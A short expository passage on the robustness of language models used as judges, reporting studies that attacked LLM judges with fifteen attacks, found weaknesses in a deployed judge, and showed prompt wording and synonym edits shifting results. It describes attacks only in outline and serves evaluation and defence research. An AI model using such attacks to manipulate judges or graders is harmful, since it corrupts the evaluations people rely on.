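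The wording of an LLM judge's instructions also affects its robustness. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested judges with 15 attacks and found new weaknesses in one that Alibaba had deployed on its PAI platform. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that describes these experiments, changing only the prompt template could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A developer who rewrites the prompt after a test should therefore repeat the test, even if the model hasn't changed.

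Invalid edits also distort tests of language models used as judges. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers, and replacing words with synonyms reduced its reliability more than introducing typing errors or adding words did. The researchers examined two answers that the model marked wrong after synonym replacement, and noted that the model can reject an answer when the replacement changes the meaning or breaks the grammar. If a replacement made a correct answer incorrect, the model was right to reject it, but the test still recorded an error.
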